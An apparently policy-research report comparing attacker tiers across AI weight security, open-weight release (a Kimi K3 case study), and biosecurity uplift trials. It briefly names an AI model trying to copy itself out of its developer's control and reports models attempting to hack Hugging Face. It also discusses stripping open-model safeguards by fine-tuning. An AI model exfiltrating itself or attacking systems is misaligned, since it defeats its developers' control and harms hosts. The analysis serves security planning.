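In July 2026 RAND extended the framework from model weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that developers use to build better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) keeps the five operational capacity levels and adds five matching insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. It lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories, 38 from the earlier report and six new. The new ones, such as drawing on a former employee's knowledge or glancing at someone's screen, mostly arise because people can see, overhear or remember an idea.

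Model weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but an idea may be recorded in code and documents and known to dozens of people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal need-to-know practice. By ISL5, nobody is allowed to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to live on site.

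The new study found several attacks feasible even for OC1, including software supply chain compromises. In 2024, the two vectors closest to supply chain compromises scored 1 for OC1. The change does not show that amateurs have become more capable, because the asset and the scoring method are both different. The 20 experts in the new study gave each attack a yes-or-no rating, and their combined answers were converted to a five-point scale. If the score reflects the share of experts who answered yes, a middling score means that they were split, whereas in 2024 it meant about a 50% chance of success.

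The new study also suggests why experts disagree about the upper tiers. Some experts from conventional cyber security questioned whether costly physical protections were worthwhile, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential for defending against states.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish the ability to steal something from the ability to use it. A stolen training method is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights are useful immediately. An attacker's tier, which rates its ability to steal, may therefore be a poor guide to how much it would gain from having a model.

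*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed requirements for the highest security level and takes its main adversary directly from OC5. Version 0.1, a draft, comes from a task force that includes security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre companies. It adds to a US government catalogue of security controls and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. It is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and switch it on within six months of deciding to.

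The draft keeps weights in enclaves, each within a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that even an attacker who defeats the other defences cannot extract the weights. The limit works because the weight files are large. At an illustrative 10 kilobytes a second, one terabyte would take more than three years to copy.

Thiergart and colleagues cover tampering and sabotage as well as theft, including by an AI model that tries to copy itself out, which they class as an insider threat. They leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading AI organisations does not reach SL5.

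### Attackers who use AI themselves

The definitions of OC1 to OC5 stayed the same between the 2024 and 2026 reports, but attackers' tools changed. In a later policy proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make adversaries with fewer resources increasingly capable. It is unclear how the scale should account for this.

Suppose an amateur spends $1,000 on running a model and achieves what would otherwise take ten professionals several months. The operation is still OC1 if tiers are defined by the resources used, and the OC1 scores then need to rise. If tiers are defined by capability, the operation is now OC3, and the scores can stay the same but many more people can run OC3 operations. RAND's wording, "less capable than or comparable to", favours the second reading, but the definitions do not specify whether the person used for comparison also has an AI model.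 In the expected-harm calculation, the first reading raises the chance of success within a tier, while the second moves attackers into a higher tier. An analyst who did both would count the same uplift twice.

GLM-5.3 built working Firefox attacks for roughly $1,000 each, which is the entire OC1 budget. In 2024 RAND gave $500,000 as an example of what analysts might estimate for buying or developing an attack on the Chrome browser. The tasks differ because GLM-5.3 had a security fix to work from. Even so, the OC1 score of 2 for exploiting known but not fully patched flaws is probably out of date. RAND marked seven of the 38 vectors as able to change very rapidly, and exploiting such flaws was not among them.

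## Publishing weights as giving access to every tier at once

RAND's security levels rate how hard a model's weights are to steal, but once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, from an amateur at OC1 to a state agency at OC5. On this argument, a release gives all five tiers access at once, however well the developer guarded the weights before. RAND excludes published models from its framework and holds that the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it.

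Publishing a model's weights gives attackers in every tier access to it, but how much each attacker gains depends on what they could already do. An attacker who could already have stolen the model, built an equal one or got the same help through hosted access gains little from its release.

### Gains by tier

Building an equally capable model takes data, know-how and more money than most attackers have. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Both sums are far above the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation but well within the $1 billion budget of an OC5 operation, though a state could fund a training programme separately from any cyber operation.

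The table applies the three tests to an imaginary leading model whose developer protects the weights at SL3, monitors hosted access and bans users who misuse the model. The entries are judgements based on RAND's definitions, not measurements.

| Tier | Could it have stolen the weights? | Could it have built an equal model? | Could it have got the same help through hosted access? | Gain from release |
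|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Very unlikely | No | Only what the safeguards let through | Unrestricted help, if it can pay to run the model |
| OC2 | Unlikely | No | Somewhat more, with skill and patience | Unrestricted help, with no risk of a ban halfway through an attack |
| OC3, syndicates and terrorist groups | Unlikely | No | Much of it, but with bans and records that police could obtain | Private use on a large scale, and a model to adapt to its own work |
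| OC3, insiders | Unlikely, despite a head start | No | Much of it, perhaps through their job | Little beyond what any outsider gains |
| OC4 | Quite possibly | Rarely | Most of it, but a foreign company could see the requests | Secrecy, and no need for a costly theft |
| OC5 | Probably | In a few countries | Most of it, with the same exposure | Little, if its own models are as good |

Publishing the weights changes access most for the lowest three tiers, which SL3 was keeping out. SL1 likely stops only OC1, so stronger attackers may already have stolen the model from a developer at that level without the developer knowing. Publication therefore changes access more for a well-guarded model than for a badly guarded one.

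Theft and publication also differ in how many people end up with the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats stolen weights as posing risks similar to those of open weights, since a thief can remove the safeguards and has no reputation or business to protect. But a state that steals a leading model has good reason to keep it from its rivals, in which case only one more party has it. The risks become nearly the same if the thief, or a careless employee, puts the weights online. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

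### Attackers who would gain but could not steal

The lowest tiers matter most where a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the safety policy for Google DeepMind's models, defines a threshold at which a model gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google says a leak of such a model's weights could be highly damaging because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. It adds that the actors likely to gain most are unlikely to pose much threat of theft at the OC3 level.

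On that basis, Google recommends only moderate security for these weights. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) set the level at SL2. The April 2026 version kept the reasoning but raised the level to "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. The higher level makes sense if a stronger thief might pass the weights on to weaker attackers.

Google's remark is about theft, and publication would reverse its implication. Moderate security keeps out attackers who would gain a lot from a model but cannot steal it, so a release gives the most to those same attackers. Google may accept a lower level of security if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks, but it would still have to find that safeguards had reduced the risk of misuse to an acceptable level. Several of the safeguards it lists, such as monitoring, user verification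 and action against accounts, work only if users reach the model through a hosted service.

By contrast, Google thinks well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. It still thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much to be worthwhile, given automated defence and social adaptation. The case for tolerating a leak here is therefore that defenders are capable, whereas in the other domain it is that the likely thieves are weak. Only the first reason could still hold if the weights were published.

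### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot also released a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). These are of little use to an amateur but may help a state or company that trains its own models.

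The licence that accompanies the weights in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone use, modify, republish and sell the model. It requires users to obey the law but lists no other forbidden uses. A business that sells access to language models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Very large commercial products must display the model's name. Neither condition applies to purely internal use. Lv calls this a modified MIT licence (MIT is a common open-source licence), but Willison points out that Moonshot dropped that description for K3 when it added the condition on businesses that sell model access.

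UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before its weights came out. On a test of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model in June. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole path once in ten attempts.

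These results indicate that K3 added something to what attackers could already download, but far less than publishing a leading closed model would have. The evidence is preliminary, because K3's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few tests and one success in ten attempts gives only a very rough estimate of reliability. As in AISI's tests of GLM-5.2, nobody was defending the network, and the attacker began each attempt already inside it.

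The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks, which changes the hosted-access column of the table. Before 27 July, someone with an account could apparently get much of this help from Moonshot's own service, so for cyberattacks the release mainly added privacy, permanence and the freedom to modify the model. It also added capacity, since Moonshot had stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand exceeded its computing power, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

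Moonshot took a different approach to K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities before publishing the weights. A reduction in ability could remain effective after release better than a trained refusal does, since an attacker would have to train the model to regain the ability instead of just removing the refusal. How much better depends on how Moonshot made the reduction and how easily further training can undo it.

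### From having the file to causing harm

Downloading K3 is the easy part. On a home connection of 100 megabits a second it takes about a day and a half. Running K3 is much harder. It uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each piece of text it produces, but the computer has to hold all 2.8 trillion in memory. Moonshot recommends 64 or more specialised AI chips, according to Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*. Fewer can be enough. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes a run on 32 rented Nvidia H100 chips the day after release, at $64 an hour. The model was answering requests 11 minutes after the operators started the software. Hyperstack rents out chips and wants the job to look easy, and its price was for spare capacity that it can take back from the customer. The run still gives a rough idea of what each tier can afford:

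| Tier | RAND's upper budget | Running time at $64 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | Under 16 hours |
| OC2 | $10,000 | 6.5 days |
| OC3 | $1 million | About 21 months |

An amateur who spent the whole budget this way would have less than a day with the model and no money left for the attack. Only attackers at OC3 and above could run their own copy for the length of an operation.

The amateur can spend less by using copies that other companies host. On the day of release, seven providers offered K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, and Willison found that most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. A token is about three quarters of a word, so $1,000 buys roughly 50 million words of output. NVIDIA also hosts a trial copy. Customers of these services again have only hosted access, but several companies now control that access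 instead of one, and an attacker can look for the least careful one.

Modifying the model takes more skill than running it, and usually more computing power. The $200 spent removing a Llama 2 model's safety training is a poor guide to the cost for K3, which has 40 times as many parameters as the largest Llama 2 model. A syndicate with ten professionals and $1 million could probably do it, but an amateur working alone probably could not. Cyberattackers may have little reason to try, because K3's safeguards did so little in the government tests.

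An attacker who has a modified copy of the model running must still carry out the rest of the attack. The claim that publishing weights arms attackers in every tier at once is therefore true of the first step but less true of each later one.

### One modified copy for many users

Lacking the skill to run or modify a model doesn't necessarily stop an attacker, because someone else can do that work. If one skilled person removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, everyone who downloads that copy gets a model without safeguards, without needing the skill to remove them.

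A harmless version of this happened with K3. *Kimi K3*, a listing by the chip rental company Vast.ai, offers heavily compressed copies that fit on a single server and were made by a third party, Unsloth. Compressing a model of that size without ruining it takes specialist skill, but a customer only has to select the finished copy. The compression probably reduces quality somewhat, but it also lowers the hardware barrier, since the original needs either several servers of older chips or one server of the newest chips.

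The chance that somebody makes and shares a modified copy can be high even if few skilled people want to. If 500 people could do it and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one copy appears is more than 99%. A planner therefore needs to consider whether the most skilled attacker willing to share a copy could remove the model's safeguards, rather than whether an OC1 attacker could.

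Better safeguards could make the first modified copy harder to produce, but developers cannot count on them to hold. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick into misuse than other Chinese open models, but warned that people who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) similarly predicts that attackers who hold the weights would probably develop new methods of malicious fine-tuning to defeat future defences. A defence that lasts some months may still be useful if a stronger open model would have arrived by then anyway.

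Sharing removes only the barriers in the file or the software around it. It doesn't provide laboratory experience, money or access to a target. An unskilled user can't easily check whether an anonymous copy works as promised or contains a trap. Hosting sites can delete copies openly advertised for harm, which makes such copies harder for casual users to find.

### Chips, hosts and defenders

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control on publication but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A developer can still withdraw a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models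 off for customers worldwide. No government order could have switched off K3 worldwide after 27 July.

Some control remains over the computing power needed to run large models. Chip rental companies and model hosts know their customers' payment details and can refuse service, and a government can require them to make checks. Moonshot also has some leverage, because large hosting businesses need its agreement, and it could require safeguards in return. The published licence doesn't require them, and smaller hosts don't need Moonshot's agreement.

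These controls mostly affect attackers who have to rent computing power. A state agency with its own data centre can ignore them, and a syndicate may find a lax provider or use stolen accounts, but an amateur has fewer alternatives. The remaining barriers therefore hinder the lowest tiers most, which is useful because those are the tiers that theft protection was keeping out. These barriers will become less effective as smaller models gain similar abilities. Chip controls would also have to cover more than one manufacturer, since vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide from an open-source project for running models, lists both AMD and Nvidia hardware as verified for K3.

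Defenders gain from publication too. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, the site that hosts K3's weights and those of many other open models. Hugging Face fought them off with considerable effort and with the help of open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This one case is weak evidence about the balance between attack and defence, and Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most organisations. Defenders also vary in capability. A large bank can run an open model over all its software and repair what it finds, whereas a small hospital may have nobody to do either. If the release mostly strengthens OC1 and OC2 attackers and the most capable defenders, the most likely new victims are the organisations with the weakest security.

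The defensive benefit also varies by type of harm. A software supplier can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute. This difference, which Google's two rationales reflect, makes the defenders' reply much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

### Security duties under the EU Code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) follows RAND's logic on public weights, since a developer's duty to protect a model's weights ends when it publishes or securely deletes them. The Code covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, and Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes it as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign must state which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and non-state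 external attackers. The Code cites RAND's 2024 report as an example of relevant guidance.

A signatory may also put a model on the market only if it has judged the risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case people circumvent the model's safeguards. The safeguards must be robust enough against attacks, including fine-tuning, for the way the developer plans to distribute the model. The Code suggests holding back the weights at first as one way to stage access. Moonshot did roughly this with K3, offering hosted access for 11 days before publishing the weights, which gave the British and American institutes time to test the model.

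Some of the Code's remedies work poorly for open weights. If a risk becomes unacceptable, a signatory may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but it can withdraw only the copies it controls. Monitoring after release is more feasible because a developer can do some of it without access to users' requests. The Code's examples include watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use a model.

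The Code also exempts a model from the security duties if it is less capable than at least one model with public weights. As with marginal risk, the reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download for free. One developer's release can therefore end another developer's duty to protect a weaker model. Google likewise says it may adjust its recommended security if public models with weaker protection are about as capable.

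The exemption does not specify which capabilities count. K3 was closer to the closed frontier in general ability than on the hardest cyber tasks, so a closed model might be weaker than K3 overall and still better at attacking networks. An exemption based on overall ability would leave that model's weights with less protection than its cyber abilities warrant. The comparison would therefore have to be made separately for each kind of harm.

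## Lone actor, terrorist group and state programme in biosecurity

Biosecurity planners usually sort the people who might misuse biology into lone actors, terrorist groups and state programmes. RAND's cyber tiers grade a single operation by its staff, time and budget, whereas the biosecurity categories describe the attacker's type of organisation, from which planners infer the resources. That inference can be wrong, for example when a lone actor is a trained scientist or when a group has plenty of money but no scientists.

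### What planners assume about each category

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) defines a lone wolf as an individual, or a group of up to five people, who wants to cause harm and takes no direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. Planners generally assume that such an actor has modest funds, little access to a professional laboratory, and months rather than years to spend on the project. Few other people know about the plan, which helps keep it secret, but the lone actor has nobody to ask when an experiment fails.

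A terrorist group can divide the work, rent premises, survive a few failures and perhaps recruit a scientist, but each extra member might talk to the police. A state programme has salaried specialists, purpose-built laboratories and many years to work, and its experienced staff can train newcomers. It does not need to hide from its own police, though foreign intelligence agencies will look for it.

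Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, sets out five finer classes, drawing on criteria from NIST. The second column below shows roughly which of the usual categories each class belongs to.

| Class | Customary category | People | Laboratory | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | Lone actor | One to five, none with more than an undergraduate degree | Basic home set-up | $10,000 to $1 million |
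| Highly skilled individuals | Lone actor | One to five with relevant doctorates | Possibly a university facility | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Somewhat capable group | Terrorist group | Up to tens of people with relevant doctorates | Moderately sophisticated | $1 million to $100 million |
| Moderately capable group | Terrorist group or state programme | More than tens of people with relevant doctorates | Purpose-built | $10 million to $1 billion |
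| Highly capable group | Usually a state programme | World-class team from industry and academia | State of the art | $100 million to $10 billion |

The two classes of individual have the same budget and differ only in training and laboratory access, so budget is a poor guide to what a lone actor can do. The smallest budget in the table is ten times the limit for RAND's OC1, so an "amateur" in a biosecurity plan may be much better funded than one in a cyber security plan.

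State programmes also vary widely in cost. Righetti cites estimates of $30 million for South Africa's biological weapons programme, $80 million for Iraq's, $700 million for the American one and $35 billion for the Soviet one. Righetti also reports that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, twice the South African figure, although only the cult's figure is adjusted for inflation. Knowing only whether an attacker is a group or a state therefore tells a planner little about its budget.

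Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed another finer split in 2024. They separated individuals from groups and graded both by several skills. This makes it easier to ask which skill a model would supply, and to whom.

### Tacit knowledge and levels of expertise

Tacit knowledge is the skill that biosecurity specialists argue about most. It is practical skill that people gain by doing the work and by working with others who can do it. Someone can follow a published laboratory method line by line and still fail, because the method doesn't explain how healthy cells look or which small departures from it matter.

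The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge in 2010. Weak tacit knowledge is practical detail that people could write down but usually don't. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as a steady hand. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's work. A language model probably helps most with the first kind, since it can supply missing details and answer questions about them. It can explain how to practise a hand movement, but the person still has to practise. A model seems least able to replace years in a working research team.

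Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied past weapons programmes, sorted people into three levels of expertise in a 2014 book. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* uses this division, together with Collins's, to draw the boundaries between its own tiers:

- A novice has a general education but no specific or practical expertise.
- A sub-expert has advanced theoretical knowledge of a discipline but has never worked on developing a weapon.
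- An expert has both the theory and the practical experience.

These levels do not correspond to the usual categories of lone actor, terrorist group and state programme. For example, the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States was a lone actor and an expert. A wealthy terrorist group may consist entirely of novices, and a new state programme may have to start with sub-experts.

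An expert needs little help from a model, but a sub-expert could plausibly gain more than a novice. A microbiologist who has never worked with a particular kind of organism already knows how to run an experiment and can often spot a bad answer, so a model has less missing knowledge to supply. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines.

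The same review reports a dispute over how much the need for tacit knowledge still hinders novices. It describes limited practical skill as a significant barrier, but also cites an argument that people overstate it. To test models' tacit knowledge for the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used unpublished multiple-choice questions whose answers should be obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the procedure. All the tested models beat 63%, the 80th percentile among experts with doctorates, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. The results show that models have absorbed much of what specialists regard as tacit knowledge, at least in its weak form, but a multiple-choice test cannot show whether a novice with such a model could do the work.

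### The same information in different hands

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that the danger of biological information depends partly on who might misuse it. A finding that is hazardous in the hands of a rogue state can be harmless to give a would-be bioterrorist who lacks the money, time, equipment or tacit knowledge to use it.

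Attackers also differ in what they could discover for themselves, which affects whether scientists should publish. If the likely misusers are a few sophisticated organisations, scientists can widely share information that is easy to discover, because those organisations probably know it already and honest users benefit. Publishing the same information can be risky if the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, since many of them would never have discovered it.

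In a hypothetical example, five states and 1,000 amateurs want a certain finding. Each state has a 95% chance of discovering it unaided, and each amateur has a 5% chance. Publication would then inform an average of 0.25 states and 950 amateurs who would not have discovered it themselves. If a state has a 50% chance of being able to use the finding and an amateur has no chance, publication adds an average of 0.125 capable attackers. If an amateur has a 1% chance, it adds about 9.6. The decision depends almost entirely on whether an amateur's chance of being able to use the finding is zero or just small, which is very hard to measure.

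Lewis and colleagues offer some rules of thumb for judging how hazardous a finding is. A finding is more hazardous if it adds a lot to what is already available, if it is the hardest part still missing, or if it can replace another resource that attackers lack. Uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it.

They don't conclude that secrecy is always safer. In 2013 researchers withheld the genetic sequence of what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin because they thought no antitoxin worked against it. This kept most other laboratories from working on a countermeasure. When some of them eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original finding about antitoxins. Secrecy about bird flu research may hinder a terrorist, but it may also hinder the laboratories that watch for dangerous changes in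 nature.

The recommended compromise is to disclose information in the way that most favours honest users over attackers. This can mean checking who gets access, or relying on obscurity, for instance by leaving a finding in specialist language or not drawing attention to its possible misuse.

Neither option works well for open weights, which anyone can download. Obscurity also offers less protection once people have a capable model, whoever released it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) points out that language models can explain expert concepts in accessible language, which lowers a barrier that used to keep such knowledge among specialists. Unlike a published paper, a model can also answer follow-up questions and adapt its explanation to what the reader doesn't understand. The decision to release a model therefore now affects the chance that amateurs can use a finding.

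### Why simple methods may attract terrorists

*Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues, 2011) looked at how easily terrorists could copy various kinds of research. The researchers reviewed 27 assessments of bioterrorism published between 1997 and 2008, listed the research activities those assessments raised as concerns, and held a workshop where experts scored the activities. The study did not cover state programmes.

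The experts scored each activity from 1 to 3 for expertise and again for equipment, where 3 meant a low barrier. Suk and colleagues multiplied the two scores, for a result between 1 and 9. Only one of the 20 activities scored 9, and it required neither advanced skill nor special equipment. None of the others scored more than 4, and 13 scored 1, including most of the sophisticated genetic work that dominates public discussion.

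Suk and colleagues concluded that simple methods may be especially attractive to terrorists and that biosecurity discussions focus too much on advanced ones. The best-known successful biological attack by a terrorist organisation gives this view some support. In 1984, the Rajneeshee cult used simple means to make about 751 people ill in the United States. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) similarly argues that AI's most likely violent misuse is to make attacks with guns and explosives more effective.

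The score measures how easy an activity is, so it covers the chance of success and perhaps the number of attempts, but not the harm each success would do. An unlikely attack that could start an epidemic may still account for more expected harm than a likely one that makes hundreds of people ill. Multiplying the scores is also a rough method, because nobody has shown that an activity scored 3 is three times as easy as one scored 1.

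The two separate scores are still useful for thinking about AI. If a model removed the expertise barrier completely but left the equipment barrier unchanged, the 13 activities at the bottom of the list would rise from 1 to 3, still well below the simplest activity.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about the lowest category. It reports a randomised controlled trial, which assigns the help under test by chance so that the groups should otherwise be similar. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and 81% were undergraduates.

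All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. Then 76 used the internet alone, and 77 used the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so in this respect the trial resembles using open-weight models with their safeguards removed.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together simulate the laboratory work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals but no methods, and they had to work out which materials to use. The judges did not know which participants had used an AI model.

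The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. In cell culture, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but reached it among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

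People with models also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the model group succeeded. In a post-trial analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models lower success, to 2.62.

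The trial was too small to settle the question. Before it began, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results suggest that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but the trial could well have missed a moderate benefit.

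The results on tacit knowledge are mixed. Specialists had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because videos show movements that text has to describe. DNA assembly, which depends more on analysis and on choosing the right materials, proved much harder. The models often gave wrong answers about it, and novices lacked the knowledge to spot them easily.

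The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or avoid detection, and the tasks were separate exercises instead of a complete project. It was harder in other ways, because participants could work for at most 156 hours, could not study between sessions and could not ask another person for help.

### Written tasks and the gap between the trials

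Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when novices worked entirely on computers. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions, alternating between using models and working without them. The other 47 had a technical background and some programming experience, and most of them did one long coding or problem-solving task, either with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

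With models, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times its original level. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. In the exception, they had already received the key scientific paper, so the model had less to add.

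On three of the four sets with an expert baseline, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. On a test of practical virology questions, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices without models 5.1%. The comparison may favour the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that many novices either asked poor questions or overruled good answers.

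Nearly 90% of the participants with access to models gave no indication of trouble getting past safeguards. This is weaker evidence than a test of the safeguards would provide, since the models may never have refused some participants' requests.

Different models cannot explain the gap between the two trials, because both used leading models from about the middle of 2025 and several were the same. Chance is an unlikely explanation too. For the core laboratory tasks, the range compatible with Hong and colleagues' data ends at 2.62 times the success rate of the internet group, below the rise on written tasks. Several differences between the tasks probably matter more:

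- A written question needs one right answer, while a laboratory project needs a long series of steps to work. If a model raises the chance of success on the first of three tasks from 55% to 69%, and the other two stay at an invented 30% each, the chance of completing all three rises only from 5.0% to 6.2%. It would take thousands of participants to detect that.
- A novice can copy a model's answer into a form without understanding it. In the laboratory the novice has to carry out the instructions, recognise that something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get help.
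- On the written tasks, people without models nearly always failed, which left plenty of room to improve. More than half of the laboratory participants without models learned to grow cells.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a third trial, in which 527 people with a little scientific training were asked to write attack plans, some with the internet and others with an unreleased model. Amazon staff and a consultancy, Nemesys Insights, ran the study. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. The model gave no material uplift in biology, even though specialists rated 19% of its biology instruction as equal to an expert's or better. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, which no longer appeared in a new test after the developer added safeguards.

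To count as "material", an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. A model could help somewhat without meeting this standard. Gupta and colleagues also scored plans that nobody carried out, so the result depends on the specialists' judgement of what would have worked.

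### Which attacker a trial represents

The people in these trials stand in for attackers whom researchers cannot recruit. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running such studies. The specialists saw recruitment as a central limit on what a study can show. Students and professionals differ from real adversaries in their motives and constraints, so a result applies to an attacker only as far as the study reproduces the motives and constraints that matter.

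All three trials call their participants novices or non-experts, but the word covers different people in each.

| Trial | Who took part | What they did | Attacker they best represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Mostly undergraduates, almost no laboratory experience | Laboratory tasks | A lone novice who somehow has a good laboratory |
| Zhang and colleagues | People with little or no experience of complex experiments, some of them skilled at programming or at testing models | Written and coding tasks | A lone novice at the planning stage, possibly good with computers |
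| Gupta and colleagues (biology) | People with at least one relevant college course but no completed degree in the field | Written attack plans | A lone actor with $7,500 and a little training |

Gupta and colleagues say they chose this narrow band because people with no training could not act on a model's advice. By their reasoning, people with more training could already plan an attack, and safety policies are concerned with whether a model enables somebody new. This second reason fits Ouagrham-Gormley's experts much better than her sub-experts, who know the theory but lack practice. A person with a completed biology degree is too skilled for this trial but counts as a non-expert in Righetti's classes.

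Skill with AI also matters. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected a complete beginner to gain little from a model, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Hong and colleagues gave their participants four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis, although a picture of a failed experiment could be an obvious thing to ask about. However, participants who used the models more were not more successful, so practice alone might not have improved their results. A study can also use participants who are more skilled than the attackers they represent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, warns that employees of AI companies may have more technical sophistication than many attackers.

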